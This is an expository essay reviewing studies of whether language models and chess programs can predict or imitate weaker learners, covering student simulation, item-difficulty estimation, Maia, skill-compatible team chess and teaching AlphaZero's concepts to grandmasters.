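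Critics of the paper, including Krueger and Mueller (2002), argue that its main pattern is partly a statistical artefact. A test score depends partly on luck, so the bottom quarter includes people who were unlucky and the top quarter includes people who were lucky. Even if everyone judged their ability equally well, the bottom group would seem overconfident and the top group too modest. Most people also rate themselves above average, which makes the bottom group's error look larger.

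This criticism applies to the first estimates in the grammar study, so the top scorers' original error may have been smaller than 19 points. It doesn't explain why the top scorers later raised their estimates, because the researchers had already sorted the students into groups and were comparing the same students' first and second estimates. Any effect of luck on the second estimates should have lowered those of the top scorers towards the average.

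The study has other weaknesses. Only 19 top scorers and 17 bottom scorers came back, and no group gave a second estimate without first marking tests. The bottom scorers may also have understood what they saw but been unwilling to admit it.

### What reduces the error

Trying harder doesn't seem to help much. Fischhoff's second experiment told students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending, and the ending still shifted their answers by 9.2 points, compared with 10.8 for students who had no such instruction. Tullis and Feder list other attempts that failed, including warning people about the bias, telling them to concentrate on the other person's perspective, and rewarding accountants for ignoring what they knew. Hinds had people recall their own first attempts or read a list of problems that beginners run into, but the experts went on underestimating. (Language models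 make a similar error when they imitate weaker students, even though their instructions tell them what the student doesn't know.)

Evidence about real people has helped more often, but not always. Marking five tests helped Kruger and Dunning's top scorers, and Tullis and Feder cite two studies in which people predicted better after getting information about the particular person they were judging. But feedback did not help the 13 students in Camerer and colleagues' study.

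The kind of feedback may explain the difference. The 13 students learned only the first group's average forecast, for a different company each time. Their guesses were too high for some companies and too low for others, so they would have had to notice that they always erred towards the actual earnings, which they were supposed to ignore. The top scorers in the grammar study saw other people's mistakes on a test that they had taken themselves some weeks earlier. Hinds's list described beginners' problems, but reading that people forget which button to press is probably less persuasive than watching someone keep pressing the wrong one.

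No experiment has compared all these methods directly, so the ranking is tentative. It suggests that a mind much abler than ours would learn more about us by watching us make mistakes than by trying to imagine being less able. Watching us would improve its predictions. Similarly, a tapper who has watched ten listeners fail to recognize a tune will expect the eleventh to fail too, but will still hear the tune while tapping.

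## Experiments in which language models imitate weaker students

In the experiments on the curse of knowledge, a single extra fact made people worse at judging those who lacked it. The gap in knowledge is far larger between a language model that can pass a medical licensing exam and a ten-year-old who is stuck on subtraction. Researchers can test whether the model can still predict such a child's mistakes by comparing its predictions with schools' and exam boards' records of real students' answers.

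These experiments are the nearest thing to a direct test of whether a machine can understand a less able mind. If a model predicts that two-thirds of ten-year-olds will get a question right, or that a particular child will make a particular mistake, researchers can check the prediction against the children's actual answers. Nobody keeps a similar record of what the children felt. The experiments therefore test only prediction, not appreciation, such as whether a model shares a child's pleasure at finally getting a sum right.

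### How test makers measure difficulty

The same question can be hard for one student and trivial for another. Test makers deal with this by using item response theory, which places students and questions on one scale. Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, gives the simplest version. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the student's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

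P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Suppose the average student's ability is 0 and we compare two questions, with difficulties of 0 and 2.

| Test-taker | Question with b = 0 | Question with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average student (θ = 0) | 50% | 12% |
| Better student (θ = 1) | 73% | 27% |
| Very able language model (θ = 6) | 99.8% | 98.2% |

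In practice, test makers give the questions to hundreds of students and look for the student abilities and question difficulties that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. Because this is slow and expensive, many test makers would like a language model to estimate the difficulties instead.

The bottom row of the table shows why that might not work. An average student is four times as likely to get the first question right as the second. The model gets both right nearly every time, so it would have to answer each hundreds of times before its mistakes showed which was harder. To do better, it needs another source of information about students.

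### Asking models how hard a question is

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested over 20 models on about 4,200 questions from four exams: the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge tests of English reading, and the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, the US college admissions test. The researchers gave each model a question with its correct answer and asked it to estimate how hard the question was. They then compared the model's ranking of the questions with the ranking based on real students' results, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

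The average was 0.28. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.44, while its newer and generally more capable GPT-5 scored only 0.34. The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with the students, so their errors weren't just random. The more advanced models also rated most questions as fairly easy, much as people who know an answer overestimate how many others know it.

GPT-5's average combines very different results for different subjects. It ranked the medical questions better than any other model (0.36), but on SAT maths (0.25) it beat only two much older models. The easiness of school maths doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5 answered slightly more of the medical questions correctly (95%) than the maths questions (92%).

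People can judge a problem's difficulty partly by how much they struggled with it themselves, as the anagram experiment showed. Li and colleagues checked whether the models' ratings similarly reflected their own struggles. The average model rated a question it had got wrong as harder than one it had got right 56% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. So most of the models' ratings had little to do with their own failures.

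A correlation of 0.44 is weak by an exam board's standards, but no experienced teachers rated the same questions, so we can't tell whether a good teacher would do better.

### Asking models to play a weak student

Li and colleagues also told the models to answer the questions as a weak student would. They said little about what weak students are like, because they wanted to see what the models would fill in. The models' scores barely changed. GPT-5's score fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT maths and rose slightly on the verbal questions, while GPT-4.1's score on the medical exam rose by about one percentage point.

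Telling a model to rate the difficulty of questions as a weak, average or strong student sometimes improved its ranking and sometimes made it worse. Averaging its ratings across all the roles helped, and raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think that averaging cancelled out some of the noise in the ratings. If so, the improvement isn't evidence that GPT-5 could imagine any of the students.

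Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call the underlying problem the "competence paradox": a model trained to be correct and to fix its own mistakes is asked to make a particular learner's mistakes. Real misconceptions are consistent. A child who thinks you always take the smaller digit from the larger will do so in every subtraction, and will get the right answer whenever that rule happens to give it. A model asked to play this child may get one subtraction wrong and then do the next one correctly.

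Yuan and colleagues argue that models can't "unknow" a method once they have learned it. That may be true, but keeping the knowledge doesn't by itself spoil the performance, since a teacher can play a confused pupil in a training session without forgetting arithmetic. The performer has to work out what follows from the misconception and stick to it. Yuan and colleagues give designers roughly the same advice, which is to write down exactly what the imaginary learner knows, where the learner's errors come from, and whether teaching will change them.

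### Competence leakage in conversation

Even a detailed description doesn't always keep a model in role. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied conversations in which teachers practise drawing out a child's thinking with simulated pupils. They looked for *competence leakage*, in which a model shows knowledge or skill that the person it is imitating lacks.

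One of the simulated pupils, Raphael, is a third grader who subtracts one column at a time, always taking the smaller digit from the larger. For 325 − 74, he gets 351 instead of 251. In one conversation, a teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325. Raphael's method gives 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295. In another, the model should have said that it was doing fine. Instead it explained that it had gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time, which a child who still needed the lesson would be unlikely to know.

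The 130 transcripts contain 3,339 remarks by simulated pupils. In Raphael's lesson, 67% of the departures from the pupil's profile were cases of knowing too much, compared with 55% in a science lesson and 37% in a first-grade lesson on adding. In another 8% to 12%, the pupil recognised a mistake it shouldn't have noticed or learned when it was supposed not to. But the researchers picked these transcripts because human annotators had found at least one departure in each, so the percentages show which kinds of departure are most common but don't measure how often models depart from a profile.

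Xu and colleagues then replayed moments at which a model had shown too much competence, to see whether it would happen again. GPT-5.3-chat, which had made the original mistakes, broke from Raphael's profile 62% of the time when it saw only the teacher's last question and about 90% of the time when it also saw the earlier conversation. When it had to generate the pupil's side of the conversation afresh, it did so 70% of the time. Rates in the science lesson were lower but followed the same pattern, rising from 22% with a single question to between 33% and 47% with a conversation.

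A possible reason is that, in a long conversation, the model has to keep imitating a weak pupil while the teacher prompts the pupil towards the right answer and the model's training inclines it to be helpful. The high figure for the replayed conversations may also come partly from the earlier replies, since a model that has just read replies in which Raphael is slightly too clever may keep writing him that way.

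More capable models generally slipped less often. The comparison is slightly biased against GPT-5.3-chat, because the researchers chose moments where it had already failed, but this can't explain why GPT-5.5 did better than the older GPT-4o. When GPT-5.5 was made to reason for longer before answering, it slipped slightly less on single questions but more in conversations.

### Simulated classrooms

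Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had much more success with role-play by simulating a whole class instead of one convincing pupil. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, they used 631 multiple-choice maths questions from a national test that American pupils take in grades 4, 8 and 12, at roughly ages 10, 14 and 18. They prompted a model to answer each question 300 times, as 75 pupils with very weak skills, 105 with basic skills, 75 who were proficient and 45 who were advanced. They then compared the share of simulated pupils who answered correctly with the share of real pupils who did.

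The best results came from averaging three of Google's Gemma models, which gave correlations with real pupils' results of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades, far higher than anything in Li and colleagues' study. Asking a model directly what percentage of pupils would get a question right was almost useless, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.14 for the models in the main experiment and at most 0.15 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's direct ratings of SAT maths questions reached 0.55 in Li and colleagues' study, so whether asking directly works probably depends on the wording of the prompt or on the exam.

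The models that were better at maths tended to simulate pupils less realistically. Two of the three Gemma models that simulated pupils best answered only 72% and 74% of the questions correctly when they weren't imitating a pupil. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got 92% right, but its simulated pupils resembled real ones much less. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that a model must have difficulty with the questions itself to imitate pupils who do.

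Judging by the researchers' own figures, this is only part of the explanation. A small Llama model that got 81% right produced correlations of 0.42 to 0.44, while a small Qwen model from Alibaba got 93% right and reached about 0.6. The Gemma models must have had some other advantage. Small changes to the prompts also affected the results. Giving the simulated pupils varied first names raised one model's correlation for grade 4 from 0.62 to 0.72. The researchers don't know whether this was because the prompts were more specific or because the names triggered stereotypes about who is good at maths.

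The simulated classrooms were also poor at predicting which wrong answers pupils choose. The most popular wrong answer among the simulated pupils matched the most popular one among real pupils on only 31% to 47% of the questions, depending on the model. For a question with four options, picking one of the three wrong answers at random would match about a third of the time.

So many of the questions that were hard for the children were also hard for these models, but often for different reasons. The models are a bit like the second six-year-old watching the game of noughts and crosses, who misses what the first child misses but couldn't say what mistake is coming. A teacher could use a classroom of such models to decide which questions to leave out of a test, but would learn little from it about what to explain again.

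### Predicting one pupil's mistake

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, think a model should be asked to predict what a particular pupil will do, not to role-play a weak one. Role-playing a weak pupil requires the model to suppress what it knows. It can use that knowledge when predicting, because it needs the correct method to see where the pupil will depart from it.

In their example, two towns are 300 metres apart, and someone walks from one to the other at 10 metres a minute and back at 15. What is the average speed for the round trip? The walk there takes 30 minutes and the walk back takes 20, so the person covers 600 metres in 50 minutes, an average of 12 metres a minute. The tempting wrong answer is 12.5, halfway between 10 and 15, but the average is lower because the person spends longer at the slower speed.

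The pupil in question was in third grade and had got 80% of 30 earlier questions right, but only 43% of the word problems. When the researchers had a model play this pupil or a generic one, in three different ways, it answered 12 every time. Their own method used the same model in four steps:

1. Describe the pupil in the third person, using the pupil's past answers and a matching profile from a large collection of invented students.
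2. Predict how the pupil will handle this question, including what the pupil already knows, where the first mistake will come, and how confident the pupil will be.
3. Turn that prediction into strict limits on the answer by fixed rules, for example one sentence containing one error at a given step.
4. Write the answer, check it against the limits, and write it again if it breaks them.

The model predicted that the pupil would average the two speeds, and it wrote 12.5. The real pupil got the question wrong, but the records for these questions show only whether each answer was correct, so we don't know whether the pupil also wrote 12.5.

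Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of exam answers and two sets of tutoring conversations. The gains were clearest for weak students. On a Brazilian science exam, the weakest third of students got 22% of the questions right. Models role-playing those students got around 80% right, while the new method gave 15%. Role-play gave strong and weak students almost the same score, but the new method separated them. Its ranking of individual students correlated with the real ranking at about 0.7 on all three exams.

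The match with real students depended mostly on step 2, in which the model chooses a specific mistake before it starts writing the answer. When the researchers left out that step but kept the description of the student, the model's average score on the Brazilian exam rose from 38% to 80%, compared with 39% for real students.

The method was less successful at predicting which questions a given student would miss. On the Chinese maths questions, which include the one about average speed, 75% of its predictions were correct, compared with about 53% for role-play. But these students answered 83% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been more accurate than either. On the other two exams, the method was only about three percentage points more accurate than always predicting the more common result.

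In the tutoring conversations, Jiang and colleagues counted a student's mistake as reproduced only if the model's mistake involved the same type of knowledge, came at the same stage of the problem and had the same kind of cause. Another model, GPT-5.4, made these judgments and agreed with human judges nearly as well as those judges agreed with each other. The method reproduced 32% of students' mistakes in one set of conversations and 57% in the other, compared with 17% and 11% for the best role-play.

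The method still missed many real errors and invented others that the students didn't make. Only about a quarter of the mistakes it produced in the second set of conversations matched a real one, a figure calculated from the published scores. Some of these failures are probably unavoidable, since nobody can predict a guess or a moment's inattention from a student's past answers.

Even a perfect version of the method would only require the model to predict that pupils like this one find 12.5 tempting, not to find it tempting itself, as the pupil presumably would.

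### Whether more capable models do better

The results of these experiments seem to conflict on whether ability helps. GPT-5 ranked questions worse than GPT-4.1, and models that were bad at maths simulated the best classrooms, but more capable models stayed in role as Raphael better.

In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) gave models two jobs with the same questions, which came from the US medical licensing exam and the exam for physician assistants. As judges, the models estimated how hard each question was. As examinees, they answered the questions, and the researchers used the models' success or their confidence in the right answer as a sign of difficulty.

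Newer models generally judged difficulty better. Ratings from Google's Gemma 4 31B correlated with real difficulty at 0.35 and 0.41 on the two exams, compared with 0.08 and 0.15 for a Gemma 3 model of nearly the same size. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 0.44 and 0.49. On the medical licensing questions, its correlation was higher than that of any model Li and colleagues tested, although the Claude test used only 201 of the 667 questions and a differently worded request.

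The most informative examinees were often smaller or older models. On the licensing exam it was a mid-sized model from Mistral, and on the other exam it was mostly Llama 3.1 70B, although much newer models were available. Item response theory would predict this, because a model that gets nearly everything right gives researchers few failures to learn from.

Judging, failing and staying in role seem to be separate abilities. A model acting as a judge uses what it knows about students, and more capable models have tended to know more, with exceptions such as GPT-5 on maths. A model acting as an examinee is useful because of what it can't do, so it becomes less useful as it improves. A model playing Raphael has to follow complicated instructions throughout a conversation, which newer models do better. If this is right, the success of weak models in simulated classrooms doesn't show that ability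 gets in the way of understanding, because a weak model can fail the same questions as a child without understanding the child.

The evidence for the first of these claims is thinner than I've made it sound so far.

Larger models weren't always better judges. Gemma 4 31B did better than two models with about four times as many parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Its correlation on the licensing exam rose from 0.35 to 0.42 when it only had to say which of two questions was harder. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can compare two questions without knowing how good the students are.

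### Learning from students' records

Training on real answers can make up for a lack of general ability. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared ways of predicting difficulty on a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 was the best of the large models, with an agreement score of 0.58 out of 1, but ConvBERT, a much smaller and older language model, scored 0.63.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the answers of many students, then trained a separate copy on the records of each student they wanted to imitate. In maths, the copies chose the same multiple-choice answer as the real student 64% of the time, against 61% for GPT-5.4, which was given only a description of the student. For learners of English, the copies also matched each person's usual mix of writing errors more closely. With 15 students in each subject, the small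 difference in maths could easily be due to chance, but the gain was much larger in chess.

Yang and colleagues also tested how the simulated students responded to teaching. After a tutor's explanation, the copies corrected a wrong maths answer 92% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. But this score counts how often the simulated student reached the right answer, whether or not the real student would have, so a simulated student that unrealistically understood every explanation at once would score 100%.

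Ormerod trained models to answer at set levels of ability, labeled from "Critical" to "Exemplary". The resulting estimates of question difficulty were at least as good as those from earlier methods. In Li and colleagues' study, telling a model to answer like a weak student had done almost nothing, so the training seems to have given the labels a meaning they lacked before. Similarly, seeing others' actual mistakes has helped people more reliably than trying to take others' perspective.

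### Whether models expect people to be rational

People often don't do what would serve them best, and students' errors are one example of this wider problem. In an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people prefer a guaranteed 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, although the gamble is worth 3,200 on average. A model based on the assumption that people maximise their average winnings would predict the wrong choice.

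Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, found that leading models of the time overestimated people's rationality, both when predicting people's choices and when simulating them. They tested the models against a large collection of human decisions. People also expect each other to be more rational than they are, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the models matched this expectation better than they matched people's actual behavior. The models may have learned it from human writing, in which people usually give reasons for what they did.

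Later tests suggest that the problem hasn't gone away. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models took the place of people in business experiments, such as deciding how much stock to order or forecasting demand. The models erred in the same direction as people, for instance by reacting too strongly to new sales figures when demand was stable and too weakly when it was changing. But on average, their decisions were closer to optimal than people's were.

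Other studies test what models choose for themselves, but a model may be very good at predicting choices it wouldn't make. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models which reason before answering make more consistent choices than models which don't. The reasoning models also had their own oddities, such as almost always refusing bets with unknown odds. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, where people tend to make mistakes.

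To study the reasons behind models' choices, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of various products. They described each purchase as either something like a treat or a routine errand. Every model chose the premium version more often when it was a treat, as people do. The theory being tested was that people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably produced them. As in the simulated classrooms, the models often matched human behavior without matching the reasons for it.

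## Experiments with chess programs and weaker players

Chess records are much more detailed than exam records, which sometimes show only whether each answer was right. Websites have stored over a billion games move by move, including every mistake, along with the players' strength and the time they took. Strong programs can identify the best move, and they have been better than any human since about 2005, so nobody disputes which side is more able.

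### How ratings measure a gap

Chess players usually express strength as an Elo rating, a number that rises when a player wins and falls when the player loses. It changes more when the result is a surprise. If a player rated A meets one rated B, and a draw counts as half a win, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
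| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Item response theory uses the same formula in different units, with an exam question in place of the opponent.

Elo ratings avoid two of the problems with IQ scores. A 200-point gap should mean the same between two beginners as between two masters, and anyone can put a program on the scale by having it play. Very large gaps are still partly guesswork. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 1100 would score about one point in 75,000 games against a program rated 3050, but nobody has played that match to test the prediction.

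### Predicting a weaker player's move

A strong chess program that is stopped from looking far ahead makes plenty of mistakes, but it still doesn't play like a weak person, because its mistakes are different. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested 15 versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, each limited to a different depth of search. They counted how often each version chose the move that a person had played on the website Lichess, where the average rating was 1525. The stronger versions matched the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones, more often than the weaker versions did.

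This seems to conflict with Collins and colleagues' finding that a player looking one move ahead came closest to people's judgments of new games. But those people had never played the games. Someone rated 1100 at chess has usually played many games and picked up habits and half-learned rules that a shallow search doesn't reproduce.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then took the kind of neural network used by Leela, a strong program that learned by playing against itself, and trained it on human games instead. The result, Maia, estimates which move players of a given rating would choose, without searching ahead. They trained nine versions for ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each was most accurate for players near its level.

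The latest version, Maia-3, matched 57.1% of the players' moves in a test of 884,049 positions from fast games, while its predecessor, Maia-2, matched 52.0% (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026). Since a player typically has about 30 legal moves, random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. But some moves are easy to predict, such as taking back a piece the opponent has just taken, so part of the score requires little understanding of the players.

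### Why the score isn't higher

Equally strong players often choose different moves in the same position. If 60% of players rated 1500 would move the bishop and 40% the knight, even the best possible program would predict the move correctly only 60% of the time. Nobody knows the highest possible score on the whole test, so 57.1% could be close to it or some way below it.

For this reason, *UniMaia* (2026) also reports the probability that a program gave to the move the person played. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) compare a program's moves as a whole with a player's usual play. They adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. When they added a search, the share of moves that exactly matched the player's fell from 45.5% to 26.3%, but the overall pattern of moves came closer to each player's.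 They warn that a program may score better on their measure partly because it spreads its moves more evenly.

The position on the board also leaves out things that affect a person's choice. Maia-3 predicted moves substantially better when Monroe and colleagues gave it the previous seven positions as well as the current one, presumably because players follow plans. In *Otter* (2026), a network given only the position matched 47.6% of moves, while one that also used time and earlier moves matched 55.2%. No program has a record of whether the player is tired or has lost the last three games to the same trick.

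The strongest players cause a different problem, which is a failure of upward prediction. A program that never calculates underestimates people who do. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) gave a version of Maia-3 the results of a Stockfish search, and its accuracy at predicting the moves of players rated above 3000 in fast games rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The search helped most where Maia-3's first choice was a blunder that the player had avoided. Weaker players might also become easier to predict this way, but Carlson supplied few search results for players rated below 2800 and none for those below 2500.

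The test also excludes the first ten moves of each game, which players may have memorised, and all moves after a player falls below 30 seconds on the clock. Including the hurried moves would probably lower the score.

Monroe and colleagues used the same network design to improve Leela, which then beat Stockfish in several tournaments. They conclude that playing well and predicting human moves needn't conflict. That is true of the design, but they trained a separate network for each job, one on games between programs and one on games between people. A superhuman program could consult Maia to predict what a novice would do.

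### A strong program with a weak partner

Chess players who follow a strong program's advice for one move often don't know how to continue. The move may be best only if the player can also find the next five. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues devised a team game that measures whether a strong program can choose moves that weaker players know how to follow up.

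Each team consists of a strong program and a weak one. Before every move, a coin flip determines which partner plays, and the partners can't consult each other. In the main experiment, both weak partners were copies of the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, who are better than about a fifth of players on Lichess. The opposing team's strong partner was Leela, which the researchers estimate played at about 3050.

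Suppose one move gives the team an 80% chance of winning if the strong partner moves next, but only 40% if the weak partner does, because the right continuation is hard to find. Another move gives 70% with the strong partner and 60% with the weak one. A program that expects to play the whole game itself will choose the first move. But if a fair coin decides who moves next, the second move is better, because it gives the team a 65% chance of winning instead of 60%.

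For each of a few promising moves, the researchers' most successful program simulated the next two turns under all four ways the coins could fall, using Maia to supply the weak players' moves. It then chose the move with the highest average chance of winning.

Counting draws as half, the program took 66.5% of the points against Leela's team, but only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Leela was therefore the stronger player but the worse teammate. Finding the best move and leaving a weaker partner with a manageable position are different skills, and Leela had no reason to learn the second because it always made every move for its side in training. Being similar to the weak partner wasn't enough either. When the researchers replaced the strong partner with another copy of the weak Maia, the team took only 7.5%.

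The program played slightly worse than Leela, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance per move compared with Leela's 1.16. But its weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's weak partner lost 4.21.

"Compatible" only loosely describes some of what the program did, because much of its advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. A version that only set traps scored 62.5% of the points, and one that only helped its own partner scored 57%. Predicting a weaker mind's mistakes is as useful for exploiting it as for protecting it.

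The program also needed a model of the kind of mistakes its partner made. It lost, scoring 44%, when the weak players were a cut-down Stockfish, which was roughly as strong as the weak Maia but played in a very different style. It did better when the weak players were imitations of 23 individual people rated between 1400 and 1900, though it had only a general model of players at about the right level. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team in 18 of the 23 cases.

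Some programs built for a partner rated 1100 lost when paired with one rated 1900, while those built for the stronger partner never lost with the weaker one. Hamade and colleagues suspect that the programs built for the weaker partner took risks to set traps that a better player didn't fall into. If so, overestimating other players did less harm here than underestimating them.

The 14% figure probably exaggerates how much playing strength a program must give up to be a good partner. The program behind that figure searched each position less thoroughly than Leela did, to save computing time. Another program, which the researchers made by retraining Leela on team games, scored 36.5% against the original Leela in ordinary chess and still narrowly won the team game, with 52%.

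All the weak players were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with people. Human experts seem to make similar allowances. In a variant called "hand and brain", the stronger partner names a type of piece and the weaker one decides how to move it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he names the piece, he often passes over the best move for one that suits his partner.

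Researchers have since tried the idea on language models. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), a weaker model takes over parts of a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model gets a reward only if the joint answer succeeds. This should push the stronger model to write in a way the weaker one can follow, although the first tests covered few kinds of task. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the method to long written reasoning, because weaker models can often make little use of the reasoning that strong models write.

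### What happens inside an imitation of a novice

An adult who lets a child win at noughts and crosses sees the fork and leaves it open, while a child who makes the same move hasn't seen the fork. Researchers can't tell from a record of the game which of these happened, but with a program they can also examine what it computes before it moves.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used Maia-2, a single network that takes the players' ratings as input and adjusts its play to match. They collected about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points compared with the best move.

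As the network processes a position, it produces long lists of numbers. A *probe* is a simple formula that uses a weighted sum of those numbers to predict the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the opponent has more attackers on a piece than the player has defenders. The researchers choose the weights using positions where they already know the answer, then test the probe on new ones.

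Jiao and colleagues built probes for 172 chess concepts, including threats on each square, pins and forks. The probes were right about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating Maia-2 was imitating. Probes trained at the highest rating were still right about 93% of the time at the lowest. When Maia-2 plays like a novice and leaves a piece open to capture, probes can usually still detect the threat in its internal numbers.

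A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Similarly, the light entering a novice's eye contains everything needed to work out that the queen is under attack, but the novice may still miss it. A probe is too simple to work out much itself, so its success shows more than that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information to choose a move. Maia-2's design also makes the probe's steady accuracy across ratings less surprising. The first part of the network extracts features of the board before the player's rating has any influence, so the simulated novice and expert start from the same description.

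*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned entirely by playing itself. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones, so a network may contain human concepts and still base its moves on something else.

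To find out whether Maia-2 could use the information, Jiao and colleagues retrained only its output layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a choice of move. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts. On new positions, when set to ratings below 1200, Maia-2 then chose the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. The figure was still 80.0% when they trained the layers only on the numbers the network produced at its highest rating. An output layer of this kind can only reweight what it receives, so the network's internal numbers at low ratings must already have contained most of the information needed to choose a better move.

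The researchers also amplified the internal signals most closely associated with a concept, without retraining anything. This raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random signals.

These are large effects, but the researchers gave the network a lot of help. They used only positions that the network could already solve at its highest rating, and trained each new layer on positions where one concept mattered. The layers did badly when that concept wasn't the important one. This is a bit like telling a novice before a move that one of their pieces is in danger. Many novices would then find the right reply, just as they can solve puzzles in a book that they would miss in a game.

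A model that represents a threat and ignores it matches a novice who fails to see the threat, as far as predicting the move goes. It seems a poor match for the point of view of a novice who is astonished to lose the queen. It may be closer to a novice who noticed the attack, got excited about an attack of their own, and forgot. Researchers could ask players just after a blunder whether they had noticed the threat, but Jiao and colleagues studied only the network. A novice's brain might also register the threat without the novice becoming aware of it, in which case the model and the novice would be more alike than they seem.

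All 172 concepts describe the current board. Maia-2's novice and expert settings might differ more in how they represent what could happen three moves later. Jiao and colleagues say they have shown the effect only for Maia-2. A similar effect might explain competence leakage, since a language model playing a confused pupil may represent the right answer throughout.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

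Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied whether weaker players can understand a stronger one. They looked for ideas in AlphaZero that don't appear in human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They started with what AlphaZero considers before it moves, which is a tree of possible continuations. Write z⁺ for the network's internal numbers at a point along the continuation it prefers, and z⁻ for those at the same point along a continuation it rejects. The researchers looked for a list of weights v such that

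v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where the dot means multiplying each internal number by its weight and adding up the results. Among all the lists that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to use few of the numbers. Each list stands for something that AlphaZero's chosen plan has more of than the alternatives, and the researchers counted it as a candidate concept. They also looked for things that a plan avoids, by reversing the inequality.

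Many candidate concepts were familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers applied two tests. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, trained it on positions that illustrated each concept, and checked whether it improved on other positions of the same kind. Then they kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. The first test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest.

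Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The grandmasters received no name or explanation for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

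Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

The study tested only four grandmasters, on about a dozen puzzles each time, so it is weak evidence about any one player. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. No comparison group studied ordinary AlphaZero puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned only that the natural move was usually wrong and to look for a strange one. Schut and colleagues think such experienced players would be less prone to this than others, but can't rule it out. A puzzle also counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, which doesn't show that the player knew why it was best.

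One puzzle shows the difficulty the players faced. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where a black pawn could attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This detour, which looks like a waste of time, drew the pawn forward and weakened the defences around the black king. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for two lesser pieces and gain an advantage, a trade that would have lost the game if the pawn had not advanced.

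In another puzzle for the same concept, the plan was to push a pawn from in front of AlphaZero's own king. Schut and colleagues try to describe what the two puzzles have in common, citing better-placed pieces and unusual long-term sacrifices, but say this may not capture the whole idea. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward.

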